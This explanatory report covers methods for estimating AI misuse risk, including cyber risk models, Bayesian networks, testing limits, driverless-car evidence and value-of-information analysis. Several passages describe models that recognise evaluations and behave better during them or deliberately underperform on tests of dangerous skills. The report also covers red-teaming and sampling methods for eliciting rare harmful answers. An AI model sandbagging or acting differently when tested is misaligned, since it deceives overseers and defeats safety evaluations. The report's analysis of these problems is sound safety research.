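Murray and colleagues report results for two levels of AI ability. One is the best performance available in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and the best agent they considered solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The other is a hypothetical AI that reliably solves every task in both benchmarks.

With the AI of 2025, the expected loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs, because AI can already write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. With the hypothetical AI, the estimates rose significantly again.

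The expected loss fell in two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms. Language models supplied these estimates, and their stated rationale was that the AI of the time would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same. At least part of the fall therefore comes from how the models expressed uncertainty.

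The analysts compared the logarithms of the changes to see which factors caused the increases. In the ransom example above, the loss grew by a factor of 4.5. The doubling of the last probability accounts for $\ln 2 / \ln 4.5$, or 46%, of that growth, and the rise in attempts accounts for 27%. Across the nine scenarios, no factor was consistently the most important, and the number of attempts per attacker never was. A rule of thumb such as "AI mainly increases the volume of attacks" would have been wrong for many of the scenarios.

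The ranges are very wide. For ransomware against small firms, the language models' estimates with the AI of 2025 ranged from $8.8 million a year (5th percentile) to $1.75 billion (95th percentile), about 200 times as much. With the hypothetical AI, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. The human experts assessing the same scenario expected much larger increases, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. They disagreed with one another far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing it.

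Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and suggest using them for relative comparisons, such as which risks to address first. This is reasonable because each estimate is a product of factors, and errors in the factors that two estimates share cancel in their ratio. Comparing two scenarios is less reliable than comparing two defences within one scenario, however, because those errors no longer cancel.

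### Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying the average probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if an attacker who succeeds at one step is no more likely than the rest to succeed at the next. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of three steps with probability 0.9, while the other half succeed with probability 0.1. The average at each step is 0.5, so an analyst who treats the steps as independent gets $0.5^3 = 0.125$. The true figure is

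$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1^3) = 0.365$$

The analyst has underestimated the risk by a factor of almost three because the first step eliminates most of the unskilled attackers. Nine out of ten attackers who pass it are skilled, so the average probability of success is 0.82 at the second step and 0.89 at the third.

Safeguards have the same problem. Multiplying the failure rates of three filters greatly overstates the protection they give if a disguised request that gets past the first is likely to get past the next two.

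Assuming independence instead overstates the risk when any one of several methods is enough. If the same attackers could succeed by any of three methods, independence would give $1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$, but the true probability is 0.635, because the unskilled half usually fail at all three. Since the error can go in either direction, an analyst cannot defend independence as the cautious assumption.

Murray and colleagues deal with part of this problem by asking experts for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. In the example, the correct answers would be 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89. This is the right question, but an expert who pictures the same average attacker at every step will answer 0.5 each time. Murray and colleagues also expect a link between the chance of success and the number of people who try, but their risk models leave it out.

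### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents such dependence in a diagram, where each node stands for something uncertain and each arrow for an influence. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. In the example, a node for the attacker's skill would have an arrow to each of the three steps. If investigators learn that an attacker has passed the first step, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the attacker is skilled from 0.5 to 0.9, which in turn raises the probability of passing the other two steps.

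*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these networks to judge when AI has made a cyber risk intolerable. Their nodes would cover AI abilities, attackers' behaviour, defences and the setting in which people use the AI. A final node could have states from "low" to "intolerable". Analysts could also use the network to work backwards from a bad outcome to its most likely causes, or change one input at a time to see which matters most.

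An analyst can combine expert opinion with data in the network by treating the opinion as a small imaginary data set. If experts put a probability at 0.2 and the analyst gives that judgement the weight of 20 observations, it counts as 4 successes in 20 attempts. If researchers then record 9 successes in 30 real attempts, the updated estimate is 13 out of 50, or 0.26. The experts' judgement has less influence on the estimate as more data is added.

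Bayesian networks, fault trees and Monte Carlo simulation can be used together. The cyber study's risk models are Bayesian networks with small fault trees inside them, and its simulations ran on experts' judgements. Jackson and colleagues therefore draw too sharp a contrast when they prefer Bayesian networks to fault trees, which they consider too static for changing AI systems, and to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs established historical data. The two proposals differ more in what they include than in their methods. The cyber study follows one attack at a time in detail and gives little attention to how defenders might respond to AI. It estimates a loss in dollars, which is useful for deciding how much to spend on defence. Jackson and colleagues include defences and other influences from the start, and aim to estimate the probability that a threshold has been crossed,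 which is useful for deciding whether to release a model.

A large network is hard to fill in. A two-state node with ten two-state nodes pointing to it needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of their states. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. Somebody still has to decide what level of risk is intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues call "a societal, not statistical, challenge".

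### Checking a risk model when few harms have been recorded

Analysts usually validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened. An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but AI has caused no comparable series of catastrophes. A short period without a catastrophe is only weak evidence about which risk model is right. Suppose one model puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 per year and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% under the first model and 99% under the second. Someone who initially considered the two models equally likely to be right would, after those ten years, give the second only a 52% chance of being right.

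Estimates of more frequent harms can be checked to some extent. In the ransomware baseline, Murray and colleagues calculated that each ten-person group would take about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, which seemed plausible for that kind of work. For the roughly 3,000 people thought to carry out such attacks, the total would be about $600 million, fairly close to the $813 million in worldwide ransom payments that the firm Chainalysis estimated for 2024. This supports one part of the calculation, but it doesn't test the recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the estimated damage.

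Analysts can also test a single step with an uplift study, in which researchers give some participants access to an AI model and compare their performance with that of participants who work without it. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions for such studies in advance. One of their risk models also predicts many more ransomware attacks per group once AI solves all of BountyBench, a trend they say security companies should be able to see. The trend would be difficult to interpret because AI models, criminals and defences all change at the same time. Better defences could hide a real effect, and a rise in attacks could have another cause.

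Jackson and colleagues suggest testing a risk model by giving it the information that was available before a known incident and checking whether it would have predicted the incident. One of their examples is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work. The campaign appears to conflict with the cyber study's estimate that the AI available in October 2025 reduced the risk of state espionage. It is evidence against the argument that AI would mostly hinder skilled attackers, although one campaign cannot refute an estimate of average losses.

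Other tests do not require data on incidents. Reviewers can check whether the network matches known attack sequences and whether it omits an important variable. In a sensitivity analysis, analysts vary each input across its plausible range to see how much the result changes. If the result barely changes, an error in that input matters little. These checks find careless mistakes and fragile conclusions, but a risk model can pass all of them and still be inaccurate.

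### Modelling choices without an agreed answer

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop with 22 experts, who left several basic choices open, including how much detail a model should have. The number of pairs of inputs that might depend on each other rises from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. Most current risk models ignore these links, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Modelling the links means estimating more numbers from the same scarce evidence. Many participants doubted that the extra complexity was justified, and Jackson and colleagues warn that fine detail can give a false sense of accuracy. In the ransom example, a single node for the attacker's skill would correct most of the error, so it seems sensible to add only the one or two shared causes that matter most.

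Most risk models describe one attack against one set of defences, but attackers and defenders both adapt, sometimes within hours. Analysts could include these reactions in the risk model, which would require many more inputs, or keep it simple and revise it often. The participants generally preferred to revise it when the evidence changes, for example after a much more capable AI model is released or a new kind of attack is discovered, rather than only on fixed dates.

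Estimates based on a handful of scenarios also leave out most of what could happen, so the workshop paper suggests that many current estimates may in effect be lower bounds on the total risk. If a true lower bound exceeded a developer's risk tolerance, the developer would know enough to act, but a low one would not show that the system was safe. The cyber study's figures are not strict lower bounds, however, because it assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not improve, and both assumptions raise the estimates. Analysts could correct for the first assumption by multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. For a product such as Claude Fable, whose protection depends on its safeguards, that factor could change the result more than any other.

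The participants largely agreed that the field will need several risk models. Weather forecasters combine models and weight each by its past accuracy. AI analysts have almost no record from which to calculate such weights, and similar estimates from different models may only reflect a mistaken assumption that the models share. Still, two models whose estimates of annual loss differ tenfold may rank the same defence first. That ranking could be enough for a security team to decide how to spend its budget, but a regulator who wanted to enforce a limit of $100 million a year could not tell from estimates of $30 million and $300 million whether the risk exceeded it.

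## What evidence each stage offers and what it costs

Better evidence could narrow the gap between two such estimates, but the best evidence usually becomes available only after the developer has decided to train and release the model.

### Planning: older models and forecasts

Before a model exists, a developer can test its predecessor and extend the trend of benchmark scores. This takes little effort but is easy to get wrong. According to figures that Murray and colleagues collected on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles in the cyber study, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025. A straight line through those two results gives about 27% for October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. Two results are too few for a reliable trend, but planners often have few comparable ones because benchmarks go out of date quickly.

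Even a correct forecast of the score would not show how much harm a model with that score could do. To estimate that, developers mostly depend on expert judgement. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected estimates from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% on the assumption that language models had several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

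Conditional estimates like this suit planning, because the specialists do not have to guess when a model will acquire the ability. But the fivefold increase is their opinion about conditions nobody had observed, and they may share a mistaken belief about what currently stops attackers.

### Training: checkpoints

During training, the developer can save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and test them. These tests give the first direct evidence about the new model. If the developer planned for a score of 27% on a hacking benchmark and a checkpoint halfway through training scores 55%, it can still stop training or introduce safeguards earlier than the model's release, when it had planned to add them.

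Each test result applies only to the checkpoint tested. Further reinforcement learning can add a skill or change the model's behaviour, so last week's result is only indirect evidence about today's checkpoint. Tests therefore have to be frequent, which in practice means using automated benchmarks that take hours rather than studies that take months. If the developer pauses the run for testing, it also pays for idle hardware.

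A high score at a checkpoint is more informative than a low one. An unfinished model may already have the knowledge needed for a long hacking task but fail because it handles tools badly or loses track of its instructions, and a little more training could fix both problems.

### Pre-release testing: benchmarks, red teams and people

Once the main training is over, slower tests become worthwhile. Benchmarks still need the fewest resources, but they measure only what someone has managed to turn into a test. Murray and colleagues looked at about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and used two. Many of the others consisted of multiple-choice questions, which imitate an attack poorly, or relied on a language model for grading.

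In red-teaming, people or other AI models search for inputs that make the system misbehave. One success proves that a failure is possible. However, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that a deliberate search for extreme failures shows where and how a model fails, but not how likely it is to fail in ordinary use. A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret, because the red team may have lacked skill or time.

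An uplift study comes closer to measuring risk, but it is expensive. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a laboratory task with ordinary internet access, and the developer wants to know whether the model doubles that share. The researchers need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If everyone works for 40 hours at $50 an hour, wages alone come to $800,000. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes more than 400 people in each group.

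A newer model may be available by the time the researchers publish their results. Volunteers who work for a week are also a poor substitute for a determined group working unsupervised for a year. Researchers have to stop before the harmful part of an attack, so they must rely on judgement to assess the last steps.

All these tests can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation. Such a model might behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous skill. Good behaviour in the test is then weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and a low score does not show that the skill is missing.

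### How much a clean record proves

Even when the model treats tests and real use alike, there is a limit to what testing can prove. Suppose it fails each independent trial with probability $p$. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which so clean a record would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

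A thousand trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and one failure in that many trials would raise it to 1.6 in a million.

Three million trials cost $30,000 at one cent per conversation, but $30 million at $10 per task for an agent that works for an hour. Somebody also has to decide whether each answer was a failure. At one minute per answer, this would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. An automatic grader is much faster, but if it misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to $6/n$.

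Test recognition weakens the bound further. Suppose the model recognises 99% of the tests and always behaves well in them. Only 30,000 of the three million trials then provide evidence about real use, so the bound rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. This correction requires knowing how often the model recognises a test, and counting the cases where it mentions being tested gives only a minimum.

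Software engineers faced the same limit with aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight program allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait, on average, more than a million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

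Some engineers had hoped to avoid this problem by extrapolating the improvement as programmers fixed bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli calculated from that trend that the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. A developer who sees a failure rate fall from one checkpoint to the next has the same difficulty, because even if the trend is real, confirming that it continues to very low rates takes as many trials as measuring those rates directly.

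Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs and that engineers can test quickly. If a program gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.3 years. Chatbots partly fit this exception, since each short conversation is a separate trial and a developer can run thousands at once. An agent that works for days on a live network is more like the flight program.

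Ashmore (2014) took a milder view in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Safety standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a team that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. The two positions are compatible, because whether testing can show that a system is reliable enough depends on how low a failure rate the decision requires.

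### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

The $3/n$ rule uses only whether each trial passed. A tester can learn more by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query might get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. A single test would almost certainly miss a probability of one in 10,000, but a probability of that size is a warning that a slightly different query might be more likely to get a harmful answer.

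They estimate this probability for each of several hundred queries, take the ten highest values and extend the pattern. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability to expect from the worst of $n$ queries, the pattern is

$$-\log Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the data. Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces a harmful answer once in $10^6$ attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in $10^4$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases would shrink it to 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore succeed about once in 60 attempts, although the sample of 1,000 contained nothing nearly so dangerous.

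Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, forecasts for the single worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but their average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been off by much more than that. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ones.

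This result is useful to a developer about to expand from a small beta test to the public, but it depends on the public's queries resembling those in the test. In the experiment, a language model wrote all the queries for a given substance from the same prompt, whereas real attackers learn from refusals and tell one another what works.

Later methods focus on measuring rare failures with fewer samples. For some queries, harmful answers appear only after 10,000 or more attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to sample from a second model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to write it. If the second model gives harmful answers one time in ten, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to write those answers, the original's rate of harmful answers is one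 in 100,000. The method needs about 5% of the samples that plain repetition would. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use no second model. They repeatedly shift sampling towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure.

These methods make a small probability less work to measure for the queries that the tester supplies. OpenAI simulates deployment with queries like those of real users to estimate how common a behaviour will be. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails*, these estimates are less precise when the behaviour is rare.

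### Driverless cars, before and after release

Driverless cars are a clear example of how evidence changes once a system is in operation, because researchers can count both crashes and miles driven. From 2009 to 2015, Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously and had 11 crashes. That was too little driving to compare their injury or death rates with those of human drivers.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to be driven to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the $3/n$ rule, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require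 about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. They concluded that test-driving alone could not prove the cars safe before release, and recommended regulations that could change as evidence came in.

The taxi company Waymo has since driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, up to June 2026. It publishes the following comparison with human drivers in the same areas.

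| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The top row amounts to about 3 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, even with so few crashes, because the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate.

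Waymo does not compare deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low to detect a difference. Its total mileage is almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths. One death would raise the required mileage to about 435 million. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it could cover 275 million miles in 16 months, but the 8.8 billion miles would take more than 40 years.

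Evidence about common harms arrived much sooner. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early comparison over 7.1 million miles that showed 80% fewer injury crashes. After nearly forty times as much driving, the figure has risen only to 82%. A regulator concerned with injuries in general could have relied on the early result, but one concerned with deaths is still waiting for a result to rely on.

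Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal regulators require, and anyone can download the data. The method follows a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The human figures exclude freeways and adjust for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most and for minor injuries never reported to the police. They don't adjust for the time of day, and they include old cars with few safety features, which makes human drivers look worse. Insurance data suggest that including these cars matters little. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for those in the newest cars.

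A harder problem is that the record combines many versions of the software. A new version has no miles of its own, so Waymo has to approve it on other evidence. In one study, its engineers simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with the software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo later uses the crash rates to check its approval process. Developers of language models are in a weaker position, since they often replace a model within months and may give the next one abilities that earlier users could not try.

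### Incidents without a denominator

A language model's developer can count conversations much as Waymo counts miles, and calculate how often users report a problem or a monitor flags one. But its logs cover only the conversations themselves, so if somebody uses an answer in an attack a month later, the developer may never find out.

People outside the company usually have only lists of incidents, which can be misleading. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives the example of driverless cars. The number of incidents in a public database rose slightly over time while the number per million miles fell, although neither trend was statistically significant. The average of 1.67 incidents per million miles looks similar to the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. But the database includes near misses and software faults and covers several places, while the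 mileage comes only from California. For most AI systems, outsiders lack even a flawed measure of use like this mileage, so they can't tell whether a doubling of incidents means the product is more dangerous or has twice as many users.

### Paying experts, or asking a language model

Where none of these sources gives a number, someone has to estimate it. In the cyber study's ransomware scenario, each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds, one for each pairing of ten risk factors with five benchmark tasks. If one estimate takes ten minutes, two rounds take each expert about 17 hours and the panel of nine about 150 hours, for one of nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues put the time needed at weeks or months. They reduced the work by not asking about steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time.

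For the other scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. On ransomware, where they also had human estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human ones by less than 6% on average and by at most 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also sometimes expected less harm from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions stated that this AI could solve all the easier tasks too.

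In September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which four leading language models forecast catastrophes. The main question is whether AI will cause an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The institute had asked a panel of human experts a similar question in May and June.

| AI-caused catastrophe by | Median of four language models | Human experts |
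|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the four language models' estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. These were more pessimistic than the human estimates, whereas in the cyber study the models' estimates were more optimistic. The two studies used different questions and models, but the contrast suggests that no simple correction will turn a language model's estimate into a human one.

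The dashboard's advantage is that it can repeat hundreds of questions whenever circumstances change. It can also estimate how a risk would change under a given condition. For example, assuming faster progress in AI over the next six months (the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast) raised the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42. A human panel would need another round of paid work to produce such an estimate.

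Language models now forecast about as well as good human forecasters on questions that resolve soon. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest between ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, down from a lead of 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and far too small a margin to rule out luck. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system.

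Such contests are more reliable than tests on past events, where a language model may have had access to the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2026) describes many forms of this leakage and warns that performance in an evaluation may not carry over to real forecasting. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2050, whether it came from a person or a language model. In the ransomware comparison, language models and experts disagreed most about quantities, so a developer with a limited budget could let language models estimate the probabilities and reserve the experts' time for the quantities.

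## When more analysis is worth its cost

A developer rarely needs all of this evidence, and some of it costs more than it could save. Before the developer pays for a study, such as a forecast, test or risk model, a decision analyst can estimate the most it could be worth. The analyst compares the choice the developer would make today with the choices it would make after seeing each possible result. If every result would lead to the same choice, the study has no value for that decision, however accurate it is.

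### The clairvoyant's fee

Ronald Howard set out the method in a 1966 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity for a fee. The highest fee worth paying is the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI). No real study can reveal more than the clairvoyant, so the EVPI is the most worth spending to study that quantity.

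Let $L(a, \theta)$ be the loss from choosing option $a$ when the true state of the world is $\theta$. Then

$$\text{EVPI} = \min_a E[L(a,\theta)] \; - \; E\big[\min_a L(a,\theta)\big]$$

The first term is the expected loss when the decision maker has to pick one option without knowing $\theta$. The second is the expected loss when the clairvoyant reveals $\theta$ first, so the decision maker can pick the best option for each state.

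A real study gives a result $r$ that is only a clue to $\theta$. The *expected value of imperfect information* (EVII) is

$$\text{EVII} = \min_a E[L(a,\theta)] \; - \; E_r\Big[\min_a E[L(a,\theta) \mid r]\Big]$$

Howard gave the example of a company bidding for a contract. With his figures scaled up, the company's own cost is anywhere from 0 to $96 million and its lowest rival's bid is anywhere from 0 to $192 million, with all values in each range equally likely. The best bid is $120 million, for an expected profit of $27 million. Learning its own cost in advance would add $1 million to that profit, and learning the rival's bid would add $27 million, although the rival's bid is only twice as uncertain. The rival's bid is more useful to know because the company can then bid just below it, while knowing only its own cost doesn't tell it whether it will win. Companies may study their costs anyway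 because they already have the accounts. AI developers are similarly tempted to run benchmarks because they are easy, even when no decision depends on the score.

In 1968, James Matheson extended the method to valuing analysis and computation. An analyst can't know in advance what estimate a more detailed risk model will produce, but can list the possible estimates and assign each a probability. Suppose a fuller analysis of the bidding company's costs is equally likely to put the expected cost at $32 million or $64 million. That analysis would be worth about $330,000, a third of the value of knowing the exact cost.

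*Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) proposes using these calculations to choose between lines of research on superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. The paper does not calculate a value for any particular study, but a simpler decision shows how the calculation works.

### Whether to study a model before adding a safeguard

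A developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous, in the sense that criminals could use it to do $500 million of damage. A stronger safeguard would cost $20 million and reduce the damage to $100 million. The losses, in millions of dollars, are:

| | Model is dangerous (10%) | Model is harmless (90%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stronger safeguard | 500 | 0 | 50 |
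| Stronger safeguard | 120 | 20 | 30 |

Without further information, the developer should buy the safeguard, for an expected loss of $30 million. With perfect information, it would buy the safeguard only if the model is dangerous, for an expected loss of 10% of $120 million, or $12 million. Perfect information is therefore worth $30 million − $12 million = $18 million.

Now suppose the developer can commission a study that gives a warning for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. The chance of a warning is 26% (8% from dangerous models and 18% from harmless ones). The chance that the model is dangerous rises from 10% to 31% after a warning, so the developer buys the safeguard, and falls to 2.7% after an all-clear, so the developer does without it. The study reduces the expected loss from $30 million to $23.2 million, so it is worth $6.8 million.

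That value is the average saving from the study minus the average loss it adds. The study correctly clears a harmless model 72% of the time, saving $20 million on each occasion, for an average saving of $14.4 million. It wrongly clears a dangerous one 2% of the time, adding $380 million to the loss on each occasion, for an average extra loss of $7.6 million. At this value, an uplift study with $800,000 in wages would be well worth its cost, provided that it was as accurate as assumed.

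The safeguard is worth buying whenever the chance of danger is above 5%, since at that point both options have an expected loss of $25 million. Information is worth most near this break-even point and less on either side (values in millions of dollars):

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best choice without more information | Value of perfect information | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
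| 1% | No stronger safeguard | 3.8 | 0 |
| 5% | Either | 19 | 11.4 |
| 10% | Stronger safeguard | 18 | 6.8 |
| 60% | Stronger safeguard | 8 | 0 |

If the developer initially puts the chance of danger at 1%, a warning from the study raises it only to 3.9%, which is too low to justify the safeguard. If the initial estimate is 60%, an all-clear lowers it only to 27%, and the developer still needs the safeguard. The study can change the decision only if the initial estimate is between about 1.3% and 17%.

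### Weak tests and combined tests

The first and last rows of the table show that a study can be worthless even when perfect information would be valuable. Howard and Matheson give an example in which a decision maker must permit, restrict or ban a chemical that may cause cancer. Knowing exactly how many people would be exposed would be worth $400,000, because high exposure would justify a ban. But the available exposure test is so inaccurate that restricting the chemical is the best choice whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing.

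The exposure test becomes useful when combined with a laboratory test of how strongly the chemical causes cancer. The laboratory test is worth $240,000 by itself, and the two together are worth $460,000. The exposure test alone cannot justify a ban or a permit, but it can change the decision after a suggestive laboratory result. In the AI example, a developer that starts with a 1% chance of danger gains nothing from one study. If it could run two studies with independent errors, two warnings would raise that chance to 14%, and the pair would be worth $1.6 million. It would need the second study only if the first gave a warning. But if a model can recognise both studies as tests, they are likely to make the same mistake.

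A single study can also become worthless if models recognize that they are being tested. With a 10% starting probability of danger and a 20% rate of false warnings, the study must detect at least 62% of dangerous models to be worth running. Suppose some dangerous models notice the test and hide their abilities, so that the study detects only half of them. After an all-clear, the chance that the model is dangerous is still 6.5%, which is above the break-even point for buying the safeguard. The developer should therefore skip the study and buy the safeguard. If it runs the study and forgoes the safeguard after an all-clear, it is worse off than if it had never run the study.

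### Waiting can raise the price

The example so far assumes that the safeguard costs $20 million whenever the developer buys it. Suppose instead that engineers could build it in during planning for $5 million, but that the study cannot begin until there is a model to test. Building the safeguard in during planning gives an expected loss of $5 million plus 10% of $100 million, or $15 million. Waiting for the study gives an expected loss of $23.2 million, plus the cost of the study. The developer should therefore build the safeguard in during planning, even though there is a 90% chance that the model will not need it.

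The safeguard's low price also makes the study unnecessary. At $5 million, the safeguard is worth buying if the chance of danger is above 1.25%, and even an all-clear from the study would leave that chance at 2.7%. The planners would therefore gain nothing from the study, even if its result were immediate and free. Perfect information would still be worth waiting for, since the expected loss would be $12 million, but no developer can get it.

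If the model is already in public use, the cost of delay is the extra damage done while the study runs. Suppose the damage builds up evenly over a year and the study takes three months. Operating without the stronger safeguard during those months adds $8 million to the expected loss, more than the study is worth. If the developer can pay for the safeguard by the month, as with a team that reviews suspicious conversations, it can start with the safeguard in place and drop it if the study shows it isn't needed. The study is then worth $5.1 million.

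David Collingridge described what is now called Collingridge's dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised preferring choices that are easy to correct later, rather than waiting until the harm is clear.

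### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have tried to calculate what such flexibility is worth. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea for land that cannot be restored once it is built on. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that a government could clear for farming. Farming would earn $100 million in each of two periods. The intact forest would be worth $20 million in the first period and, with equal probability, either $300 million or $40 million in the second.

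Clearing the forest now earns $200 million, and committing to preserve it for ever earns $190 million on average, so a conventional comparison favours clearing. But the government could wait one period, learn what the forest is worth, and then decide. It would earn $20 million in the first period and then either $300 million from the forest or $100 million from farming, for an average total of $220 million. The extra $20 million compared with clearing now is the *quasi-option value*, the gain from postponing an irreversible choice until more information is available.

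Option value is related to the value of information but differs from it. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that option value cannot exceed the value of information when the choice is all or nothing. In the forest example, learning the forest's value at the start would be worth $60 million, because the government could clear a poor forest without losing a period of farming.

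Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that define it, is similar to clearing the forest, because the developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can still restrict or withdraw it. Publishing now may therefore not be justified if the expected benefits only slightly exceed the expected harm.

But delay helps only if it brings information. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information about the consequences of developing land would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed it. This is only partly true of AI. Outside researchers may publish useful results while a developer waits, but evidence such as Waymo's crash record comes from operating the system. A developer that keeps its model switched off will learn little about how people misuse it. A limited, reversible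 release is often better because it produces evidence and keeps most of the developer's options open.

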